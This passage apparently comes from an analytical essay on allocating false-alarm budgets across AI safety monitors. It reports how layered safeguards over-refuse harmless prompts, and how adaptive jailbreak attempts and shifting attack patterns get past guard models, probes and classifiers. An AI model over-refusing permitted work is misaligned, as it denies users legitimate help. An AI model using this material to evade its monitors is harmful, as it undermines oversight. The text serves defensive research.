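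Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release, could serve as the first trial. The operator would estimate each monitor's strength from the attacks it caught and use those estimates to set the weights for live traffic. Giving no budget to a treatment that failed the first trial loses nothing by Robertson and Jaki's measure, because the treatment can no longer meet the two-trial rule. But a monitor that catches none of the red team's attacks may still catch real ones, and the operator would lose those detections by giving it a weight of zero.

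The estimates can also be very noisy. When Robertson and Jaki simulated two treatments that both had a strength of 2, the first treatment's share of the budget was usually close to 0%, 50% or 100%, with the three about equally common. Red-team results can be noisy in the same way. If two monitors each catch half of the attacks they target, and testers try 50 independent attacks against each, the measured detection rates will differ by 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time.

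Attackers can also move to threats whose monitors have a smaller share of the budget. Suppose two monitors of strength 3 watch separate threats and share a false-alarm budget of 0.2%. An equal split catches 46.4% of the harm. If 80% of red-team attacks belong to the first threat, the optimal weights give the first monitor a false-alarm rate of 0.166% and the second 0.034%. These weights catch 48.9% of the harm if real attacks follow the same pattern, 2.5 points more than an equal split, but only 38.1% if the proportions reverse, 8.3 points less. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the weights beat an equal split on average only when the chance of a reversal is below about 23%.

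### What carries over to AI monitors

Geneticists can combine years of results because a genetic variant's effect on height doesn't change when someone publishes a study of it. Attack patterns, however, can change within weeks, so weights for monitors need regular updates and should stay closer to equal than past data alone would suggest.

Genetic methods also rely on large numbers of tests. An operator with five monitors can't learn much from comparing them with one another, but can treat each monitor's check of each item as a separate test. With a million items a day, that gives five million daily tests. The covariate would then be a property of the item, such as the type of request or the age of the account, and the operator could allocate more of the budget to items where harm is more likely. For example, a tenth of the traffic could have a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of two thirds,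 for an average weight of one.

This stays within the budget only if a monitor's p-values on harmless items don't depend on the covariate, which is often untrue. A cyberattack monitor probably flags harmless coding questions more often than harmless recipes. Suppose a monitor's threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% overall, but 0.3% on the tenth of traffic with a weight of 4. If false-alarm rates scale with the weights, the overall rate rises to about 0.17%. The operator can prevent this by calculating p-values separately for each type of traffic.

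Rare harm creates a problem that is harder to solve. Independent hypothesis weighting doesn't need labels. It looks for weights that increase the number of rejections, assuming that any weights averaging one produce about the same number of false rejections. In the service from the first section, with a million items a day, the monitor caught eight harmful items and raised about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the false alarms are independent, their number varies by about 32 from day to day, four times the number of harmful items caught. A rule that maximised alarms would mostly respond to this random variation.

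*Optimal p-value weighting with independent information* (Hasan, 2017) reports that existing methods tend to do poorly when real effects are rare and weak, partly because tests with no effect dilute the signal in each group. Hasan instead ranks the individual tests by the covariate. *Optimal Covariate Weighting Increases Discoveries in High-throughput Biology* (2022) reports that this approach increases the detection rate up to tenfold where detection rates are low. The approach still needs a known or estimated relationship between the ranking and effect strength, which an operator with 52 harmful examples could estimate only roughly.

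### Known harms are mostly harms that monitors caught

Operators usually learn about real harm because a monitor raised an alarm. Records of past incidents therefore make existing monitors look more useful than they are and new ones less useful.

Suppose 100 harmful items pass through a service that runs only monitor A, which catches 60. Monitor B would catch 40, including 16 of the 40 that A misses. User reports later reveal 5 of the items that A missed, and B would catch 2 of those. In the operator's 65 known cases, A's detection rate appears to be 92% when it is really 60%, and B appears to add 3 percentage points when it would really add 16. Weights based on these cases would give B far too little of the budget, and the operator might not install it at all.

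The error can also reinforce itself. If A gets more of the budget, it catches more items of the kind it already detects, and these join the collection the operator uses to set the next weights.

Red-team data can have the opposite bias. If testers revise each attack until it gets past A, and the operator keeps only the successful versions, A will appear to catch nothing.

In principle, the operator can correct for this by weighting each known case by the inverse of its chance of becoming known. In the example, one in eight of the items that A missed became known, so each should count eight times. B's two detections then count as 16, the correct number. But the operator would have to know the one-in-eight figure, and five cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

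Geneticists have faced a related problem. *Chicdiff*, a program that detects differences in how parts of chromosomes interact, tests regions that an earlier step selected as significant. This selection distorts the p-values, so the program learns its weights from a separate random sample of the full data. Random sampling is much less practical for AI traffic. If a million items include four harmful ones that A misses, a reviewer would have to read about 250,000 unflagged items to find one.

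Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to run B silently for a trial period and review the items that only B flags, or a random sample of them. This measures B's new detections directly, without relying on incidents that A found. If B has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and a million items a day include ten harmful ones, a week's trial would take up to 7,000 reviews and find about 11 harmful items that A had missed.

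## An experiment with seven stacked language-model safeguards

The methods so far assume that monitors behave the same way together as they do alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this assumption in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* by measuring seven language-model safeguards separately and then running all seven at once. Together, the safeguards refused many harmless prompts that none had refused alone.

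### The safeguards and their false refusals

The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model that attackers can jailbreak fairly easily. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful prompts, 100 harmless counterparts, and 400 more harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures needless refusals. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more readily.

Five of the safeguards are monitors that can block a prompt, and the other two change how the model responds. Two of the monitors are token filters, which look for unusual text, and two are probes. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of these four so that each would block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

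| Safeguard | What it does | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers by itself | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks odd-looking text, using a simple statistic | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations early in the model | 15% | 17% |
| Aggregator | Has the model answer several garbled copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 20% | 31% |
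| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | Labels prompts and replies safe or unsafe | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that makes the model readier to refuse | 39% | 86% |

These rates count every harmless prompt that got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or the model refused it. The undefended model already refused 8% of the matched prompts. The rate with either of the two token filters is also 8%, because the filters blocked none of these prompts. An operator who took 8% as the filters' false-alarm rate would be counting refusals that the model makes anyway.

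The increase in total refusals can also understate how many prompts a probe blocks, because the model would have refused some of them anyway. The middle-layer probe blocked 26 of the matched prompts, and the total with that probe running was also 26, so it must have blocked all eight prompts that the model would have refused, plus 18 new ones. The early-layer probe blocked seven prompts and the total was 15, so all seven were new.

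### The full stack refused more than the separate tests implied

When the safeguards ran one at a time, 60% of the matched prompts were refused by at least one of them. If the refusals had overlapped completely, the figure would have been 39%, the refusal rate of the refusal-priming prompt. If they had been independent, it would have been 81%.

The 81% makes the overlap look larger than it is, because the calculation counts the model's own refusals once for each of the seven safeguards. If all seven left those eight prompts refused and acted independently on the other 92, the combined rate would be about 68%. The observed 60% is much closer to that than to 39%, so the safeguards' own false refusals overlapped only moderately.

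The assembled stack refused 83% of the prompts, including all 60 that at least one safeguard had refused alone and 23 of the 40 that no safeguard had refused alone. On OR-Bench, the separate tests implied a refusal rate of 90%, but the stack refused 398 of the 400 prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the additional refusals to the two safeguards that change how the model responds. The refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions, and the aggregator replaces the user's prompt with garbled copies. The model might answer a harmless question about poisons with either the garbled text or the priming instruction, but refuse with both. The guard model doesn't seem to be the cause, because the other six safeguards together refused 82% without it, compared with the 56% implied by the separate tests.

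This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of the smaller stacks they built combined only the priming prompt and the aggregator. They also suggest that the probes read activations that other safeguards had already altered. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the probes as checking the raw prompt before anything changes it.

Bonferroni does not protect against this kind of interaction, because the 23 additional refusals happened on prompts that every safeguard had let through in its own test. Suppose an operator accepts new refusals on 0.1% of harmless prompts and installs two safeguards that each add 0.05% when tested alone. If combining them causes refusals on another 0.04%, the total can reach 0.14%, even though their separate rates add up to 0.1%.

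Monitors that only read an item and raise an alarm can't interact this way if they all read the same item. The problem arises when a safeguard rewrites the prompt or changes the model's instructions, because the model and any later monitor then work from changed text. An operator with such a safeguard should count false refusals on the assembled system.

The actual percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because both sets of harmless prompts are deliberately close to harmful ones. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defenses on six open models and found more false refusals on a borderline set of this kind than on ordinary user queries. The size of the difference depended on the combination of defense and model. Vicuna-7B is also a small model from 2023, and a stronger one might cope better with garbled text. The Llama-2-7B results can't settle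 whether it would, because that model refused half of the matched prompts without any safeguards and all of them with the full stack.

### Adding six safeguards to the guard model achieved almost nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured detection with two families of adaptive tests, which adjust to the safeguards in place. They made 300 attempts against each configuration. The table shows results for the first family and the false refusals on the matched prompts.

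| Safeguards running | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 20% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model reduced successful attempts from nine to seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and more than tripled false refusals. Removing the guard model from the full stack would let 57% of attempts succeed and lower the false-refusal rate by only one percentage point. The guard model alone added 18 false refusals, but the other safeguards together also refused nearly all of those prompts.

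Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested smaller stacks without the guard model. None of the four pairs they assembled stopped more attempts than its stronger member did alone. All six remaining safeguards together did somewhat better than the strongest of them, the aggregator, cutting successful attempts from 65% to 57%. But the 95% intervals for those figures overlap, and the six safeguards produced 62 more false refusals per 100 harmless prompts than the aggregator alone.

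Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a larger improvement, to 47%, by counting a harmful request as successful only if it had got past each of the six safeguards in separate tests. They attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation in the tests could explain much of it. Two runs against the undefended model succeeded on somewhat different requests, with a correlation of 0.62. At a success rate of 74%, both runs would succeed on only about 67% of requests. Using the same method, two safeguards that do nothing would therefore appear to stop about seven attempts in 100. This is similar to the error for the four pairs, where the predictions were too optimistic by about seven to nine percentage points.

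The same randomness makes it hard to tell which safeguards duplicate each other. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation between successful attempts ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was clearly above the 0.62 correlation between repeated runs of the undefended model. Most of the correlation disappeared when Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards. An operator who saw only the 0.65 might attribute it to a blind spot shared by two monitors rather than to some requests being easier to get answered.

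Testing every safeguard on the same prompts removes some of this noise, and Alotaibi and Ahmed also did this, with 800 prompts from the first family. The guard model blocked 786. At their thresholds, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so attempts succeeded or failed identically with either one. The usual measures of overlap therefore count them as perfect duplicates. Including the undefended model in the comparison shows that they match because neither did anything.

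A high block rate can mislead as well. On Llama-2-7B, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 such prompts but prevented very little harm, because nearly all of them would have failed anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a similar pattern with a much newer model, Gemma-4-31B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, seven monitors had catch rates 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for harmful requests that the model refuses as for those it answers. Operators shouldn't count requests that the model would have refused as new detections.

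### The best safeguard depended on the test

The guard model looks indispensable in the first family of tests, but 19% of attempts in the second family got past it. The second family made only about a thirtieth as many tries per request, so greater effort can't explain the difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard model still stopped 81% of attempts in the second family. But only 22% of those attempts succeeded with no safeguards, so the guard model prevented about three successes per 100 attempts, compared with 71 in the first family. The refusal-priming prompt made no difference in the first family, where 75% of attempts succeeded, but it reduced successes from 22% to 7% in the second.

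An operator who tested only the first family would give nearly the whole budget to the guard model and switch the priming prompt off. One who tested only the second might do the opposite, even though the priming prompt causes more false refusals. Each would have measured marginal detection value correctly for the threat they tested. To set shares that work against both families, an operator needs test cases from each and an estimate of how common each will be.

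### Monitors can share misses without sharing false alarms

Karne's experiment comes closer to directly testing how to divide a false-alarm budget. Karne used four guard models and three monitors that read Gemma-4-31B's activations, and set each of the seven to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chats. Any two together flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of the chats, so each shared between a tenth and half of its false alarms with the other.

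Karne then tightened both monitors in each pair equally until the pair flagged at most 1%, which amounts to joint calibration with equal weights. None of the 21 pairs did better than the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 153 of 344 harmful requests that the model would answer. The best pair missed 163, and all seven monitors together, on the same 1% budget, missed 184.

In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would, while most of their false alarms fell on different chats. The second monitor therefore used up budget without adding enough new detections to make up for it. Karne's results are evidence against splitting the budget equally, but they don't show whether unequal shares would help. On the test data, the best unequal split can't do worse than the best single monitor, because giving that monitor the whole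 budget is one of the options.

Karne also tried converting each monitor's scores to ranks among harmless chats and averaging the ranks for each pair. Averaging missed fewer requests than separate thresholds did for 13 of the 21 pairs. The best pair, gpt-oss-safeguard and another guard model, WildGuard, missed 133 requests and was the only one whose average beat the best single monitor. Averaging did worse than separate thresholds for every pair that included Llama Guard 3, the weakest monitor, whose scores counted as much as its stronger partner's.

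False alarms overlapped even less in a study of computer security logs. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026), five language models looked for attacks in 51 recorded scenarios, some of them harmless. With logs in a condensed format, 350 distinct false alarms each came from only one or two models, and 19 came from four or more. With raw logs, only one of the 37 distinct false alarms came from more than one model.

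The "one or two" grouping hides some overlap between related models. In one task, the models judged whether a batch of log lines showed an attack. On one of the two datasets, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 115 of 145 harmless batches and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116, so at least 86 batches were flagged by both. With rates that high, two unrelated models would share about as many by chance. Still, running Pro alongside Flash would add at most 30 false alarms to Flash's 115.

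Anand and colleagues suggest that combining different models could reduce false positives. This works only if the operator waits for several models to agree before acting, which can mean missing many real attacks. In one set of logs, the attackers moved between computers 19 times, and the five models made 18 detections in total. Two or more models can therefore have agreed on at most nine of those moves.

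### Thresholds may not hold on new traffic

The middle-layer probe in the seven-safeguard experiment was supposed to block 1% of harmless prompts. It blocked 1.8% of a sample of the ordinary instructions, but 26% of the matched harmless prompts and 15% of OR-Bench. The early-layer probe blocked 1.3%, 7% and 1% of the same three sets.

The shares of the budget changed along with the total. The two probes and the two token filters started with equal shares of 1%. On the matched prompts, the probes blocked 26% and 7% and the filters both blocked 0%, which corresponds to weights of about 3.2, 0.8, 0 and 0. An operator who had carefully chosen weights on ordinary instructions would have ended up with a very different allocation on these prompts.

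This may be partly because probes respond to topic as well as harm. The early-layer probe separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Whether traffic crosses such a probe's threshold depends partly on how much it resembles the calibration sample.

Thresholds also fail on real conversations, which are a less extreme test than matched prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) calibrated five detectors on each of four language models so that each flagged 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On real user chats, some of these 20 combinations flagged up to about 30%, and in one dataset of chats, 19 exceeded 5%. The small calibration sample of 200 prompts wasn't the main cause, since calibrating one of the detectors on 200 real chats instead lowered its false-alarm rate. Thresholds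 set on one collection of real chats also held up better on another than thresholds set on the curated prompts.

Correcting the thresholds can reveal that a monitor is much weaker than it seemed. When its threshold was set on curated prompts, a simple probe on Vicuna-7B caught 76.5% of attacks but flagged 16.4% of harmless real chats. When the threshold was set on real chats, the probe caught 40.3% of the attacks.

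A small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. One detector on Llama-2-7B caught 11% of one type of attack at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. An operator choosing shares by exchange rate could switch this detector on or off because of a calibration error of two percentage points.

Having no false alarms on the calibration sample doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate on new tasks either. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a rule that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two AI models. If new replies came from the same source, the false-alarm rate would be below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. But on new kinds of tasks, the rule flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

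Failures this large may be uncommon, but they are hard to rule out. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate in one subject area and applied in another, across 20 areas. The median false-alarm rate in the new area was 7%, which many operators could tolerate, but in the worst twentieth of cases it was at least 26% to 31%. An average over all traffic could hide a subject area in which users often get refusals.

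Thresholds that meet a false-alarm budget on one collection of ordinary chats can exceed it on another. Karne's thresholds, set to flag 1% of one collection, flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second. To keep the rate at 1% on the second collection, Karne had to use thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the first. An operator expecting unfamiliar users could leave a similar margin at launch, but more harmful requests would get through. With the stricter thresholds, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 harmful requests, up from 177. After counting alarms on the new users' traffic, the operator can loosen the thresholds if the margin is larger than necessary.

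## Anthropic's classifiers under a fixed refusal budget

If a monitor blocks replies automatically, each false alarm leaves a harmless question unanswered, so the false-alarm budget becomes a refusal budget. Cunningham and colleagues compared single monitors with pairs of monitors on the same refusal budget, setting every threshold so that 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, would be refused. The monitors are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ordinary chats rarely contain requests for such help, so nearly all of these refusals were presumably false alarms.

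### Pairing a probe with a separate classifier

The experiment used three monitors for Claude Sonnet 4. One was a probe on the model's activations. The other two were separate language models that Anthropic had trained as classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. All three scored the reply while Claude was writing it and took the user's prompt into account.

For each pair, Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the two monitors' raw scores and set one threshold on that average, again chosen to flag 0.1% of WildChat. A pair therefore had the same budget as a single monitor, unlike the pairs in the robot experiment. The test set held about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get dangerous information. None came from testers whose exchanges Anthropic had used to train the classifiers.

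With the probe alone, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier gave the lowest success rate, well below either alone. Averaging the two classifiers brought only a modest improvement, even though the smaller classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap. They measured rank correlation, which is high when two monitors' scores put exchanges in nearly the same order. On the testers' attempts, the correlation was lower between the larger classifier and the probe than between the two classifiers.

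The normal model helps explain why this matters. Suppose two monitors both have strength ξ, and their scores have correlation ρ among harmful items and also among harmless ones. Averaging the scores leaves the gap between harmful and harmless items at ξ but shrinks the standard deviation to √((1 + ρ)/2). The average therefore works like a single monitor of strength

ξ√(2/(1 + ρ)).

If ρ is 1, the second monitor adds nothing, and if ρ is 0, the average is 41% stronger than either monitor. For monitors of different strengths, the best weighted sum has strength

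√[(ξ₁² + ξ₂² − 2ρξ₁ξ₂)/(1 − ρ²)].

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor of strength 4 catches 81.9% of harmful items by itself. The next table gives the detection rate on the same budget with each of four partners.

| Partner's strength | Correlation | Harmful items caught by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 84.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 93.7% |
| 3.5 | 0.9 | 82.0% |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 89.8% |

The weaker partner with a correlation of 0.5 adds about 8 percentage points, while the stronger partner with a correlation of 0.9 adds less than 3.

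The pairing experiment is direct evidence from AI monitors that an operator should allocate refusal budget to the partner that overlaps less. However, the probe was also stronger than the smaller classifier, which would have helped it at any correlation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. It also compared only two partners for the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation only on the testers' attempts. Overlap on harmless chats affects how strict a pair's threshold has to be, but they set that threshold by counting refusals on real chats, so the missing measurement matters less than it might seem.

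The researchers chose the mixing weight for each pair on the test set, which makes the pairs look better than they are. A pair tuned this way can't do worse than its better member, so the modest gain from pairing the two classifiers is weak evidence that the smaller one adds anything. Tuning matters less for the pair made up of the probe and the larger classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

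The experiment tested merged scores. Separate thresholds would probably have caught less, as they did for most of Karne's pairs. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (2026) also found that diversity helped when monitoring AI coding tasks. Its best combination of three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three identical monitors did.

### How a cascade charges the budget

In a cascade, an alarm from the first monitor only sends the item to a second monitor, which makes the final decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first monitor can therefore raise many more false alarms without frustrating users. Each false alarm uses some computation, but it leads to a refusal only if the second monitor also flags the item.

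Anthropic's production system runs a probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Blocking everything the probe escalated would have used about 110 times as much of the refusal budget as blocking only what the complete system flagged.

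The operator now has two budgets, one for refusals and one for computation. If the first stage costs c₁ per item, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost per item is

c₁ + e × c₂.

An earlier Anthropic cascade used a language model as its first stage, and its second stage used about three times as much compute per item on about 10% of the traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute, the total is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. A probe uses almost no compute, so the newer system's total is about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units. This eightfold reduction matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

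A strict first stage can still lose detections, because a harmful exchange that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the classifier. The operator should set that threshold by comparing the detections gained from lowering it with the classifier calls added. Raising the escalated share from 5.5% to 10% would add 45,000 calls per million queries, but probably few refusals, because the newly escalated exchanges have low probe scores and the probe score counts for more than half of the final score. If the final threshold were zero, for example, the system would refuse an exchange with a probe score of −2 only if its classifier score were above 2.4.

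A monitor that raises too many false alarms to justify a share of the refusal budget may therefore still be useful as a first stage. Suppose a second probe flags 3% of harmless items, none of which the first probe flags. If it could block items itself, its false alarms would be 30 times a 0.1% budget. If it only escalates them, it adds 30,000 classifier calls per million harmless items. If the final stage flags one in 2,000 of those, the second probe adds 15 refusals.

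OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first tier as a fast classifier that only decides whether a conversation concerns biology. A monitor that uses more compute then checks the conversations that do. The topic filter can be useful as a first stage even though it can't tell a harmful question from a harmless one. It would be a terrible monitor by itself, because it would block every biology student.

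The advantage disappears if people make the final decision, because each escalation then takes up a reviewer's time. In a 2026 search of its own records for security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and escalated 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to a second review by Claude. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each escalated transcript would have needed about 767,000 hours.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cascade in which the probe cleared any prompt below a lower threshold, flagged any prompt above an upper one, and sent only the prompts in between to a language model. The language model never reviews the probe's most confident false alarms, so they still count against the false-alarm budget. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Sending more than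 the best share increased the error, evidently because the language model overturned more correct decisions by the probe than wrong ones on the additional prompts.

### One classifier in place of two

Anthropic's older design had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt. A reply such as "yes, 80 degrees is right" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question, so the reply alone is not enough to classify it. Averaging the scores of the two older classifiers could not have solved this problem, because neither one read the prompt and reply together.

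Paid testers then tried to defeat each system. A method counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table also includes the two cascades, which both read whole exchanges.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Live queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
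| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many failures per query as the older pair, but the counts are too small to establish a difference. It received 24.5% of the queries sent to the two systems and had two of the 15 failures. If the systems were equally robust, it would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about a twentieth of the older pair's rate to about twice that rate. Testers would need to find about 59 failures in total to have an 80% chance of confirming a twofold difference at the 5% significance level. At the observed rates, that would take more than two million queries against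 each system.

Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the queries as independent. Testers often refine one idea over many queries, and a few skilled people may find most of the failures. The number of queries also depends partly on the system under test, because Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. They did this to leave out people who were using the program for other purposes.

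The evidence that the newer systems are more robust is stronger if we pool the three that read whole exchanges. They had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. If all the systems were equally robust, the newer ones would do at least this well between 4% and 5% of the time. But the last two tests used some different questions and a different reward scheme, so the pooled result is suggestive at best.

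The systems also protected different models: Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A more serious problem is that the exchange classifier was a larger model than the one that screened replies in the older system, so some of any improvement could come from its size.

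The refusal rates are stronger evidence for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in its first week on live traffic the exchange classifier refused about half as many queries as the older pair. If each system had handled a million queries, that would be 380 refusals against 730, a gap too large to be due to chance. Differences between the two models' users could still explain part of it.

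### Refusals on live traffic

The first version of these classifiers had a much higher refusal rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that it raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic, the sample was too small for the increase in refusals to be statistically significant.

Anthropic describes the change in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Little of that drop can be due to exchange classifiers or cascades, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, and 0.05% is only about a third lower than that. The probe cascade also refused more queries than either of the two systems before it, so its main advantage over them was that it used much less compute.

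Anthropic later accepted many more false alarms. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A less capable model answers flagged requests. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If each query has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a session of 20 queries has about a 1% chance of at least one. A weaker model's answer is also less of a nuisance than a refusal, so an operator can allow more false alarms of this kind.

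People asking about science probably saw far more of these fallbacks than the average user. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% with the safeguards on. If blocked questions caused the entire drop, the classifiers blocked about 40% of the questions the model would have answered correctly. There were also signs of this in Cunningham and colleagues' pairing experiment, where the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, even though all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

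Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one is less likely to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin." After outside researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's tests had found that weaker models could produce the same results without that method. The new detections may therefore have prevented little harm, while the additional false alarms affected people doing routine programming.

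Retraining a monitor can free more of the budget than any change to the monitor's share. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it, and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests but gives no detection rates, so it's unclear whether some of the reduction came from catching fewer harmful requests.

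Anthropic kept using the cascade design in later models. In Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe checks every request and a second model judges whatever the probe flags. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. If the share of sessions affected fell by as much, it would drop from just under 5% to about 0.7%. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. Its safeguards still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

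OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published comparable rates for live traffic. Google's closest figures come from tests by Kramár and colleagues, whose selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. They set the probe's threshold by counting a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a percentage point of missed attacks, rather than by fixing a refusal rate in advance.

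That would still allow many false alarms where harm is rare. If a service handles a million items a day and ten of them are harmful, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 items, and ten percentage points of detection is one item. The operator would accept up to 10,000 more false alarms to catch one more harmful item.

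## Gravitational-wave alerts: a shared budget in operation

Gravitational-wave astronomers publish both a false-alarm limit shared by several search programs and the results of each program under it. No AI developer appears to publish both for its monitors. The astronomers' detectors (LIGO in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan) pick up faint ripples in space from distant collisions, mostly mergers of two black holes. The search programs analyze the same detector data, and any one of them can trigger a public alert that prompts astronomers to look for the source with telescopes. A false alert wastes telescope time and the time of the experts who check it.

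Five programs look for mergers as the data arrive. Four of them, GstLAL, MBTA, PyCBC and SPIIR, compare the data with a library of predicted signals, called templates. The fifth, cWB, assumes very little about a signal's shape and looks for a disturbance that appears consistently across the detectors.

### One false alert a month, divided by six

LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis*, a page of the public guide to the alerts, sets out the rule for mergers. It works as follows:

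1. Each search gives every candidate a false-alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce a candidate ranked at least as high.
2. The collaboration sets a target for all the merger searches together, currently one false "significant" alert a month.
3. It divides the target by a trials factor of 6. This counts the five merger searches and RAVEN, a program that looks for candidates coinciding with gamma-ray bursts and other outside signals.
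4. A candidate becomes a significant alert if any one search gives it a false-alarm rate below one per six months.
5. The software groups candidates that are very close in time into one event, so an event that several searches find counts once.
6. An automatic notice goes out within about ten minutes, and experts confirm or retract the alert within a day.

This is an equal Bonferroni split, with false alarms counted per month instead of per item. The combined rate stays within the target no matter how the searches' false alarms overlap, provided each search estimates its own false-alarm rate correctly.

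Each search's share of the budget has changed as searches joined. According to LVK's *Change Log* (2025), the collaboration changed the limit in January 2020 because the search for matching gamma-ray bursts added trials. It set the trials factor to 4 in November 2023 and updated it again in 2024, when a new observing period began and more searches joined. Trevor, Cabourn Davies and colleagues (2026), in *PyCBC Live search for compact binary mergers*, confirm that throughout the latest observing run, from May 2023 to November 2025, each search was limited to one false alarm per N months, where N was the current trials factor. An older version of LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis* had a stricter overall target.

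| Rule | Trials factor | Limit for each search | Target for all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, four searches and RAVEN | 5 | One per 10 months | One per 2 months |
| November 2023 | 4 | One per 4 months | One per month |
| Five searches and RAVEN | 6 | One per 6 months | One per month |

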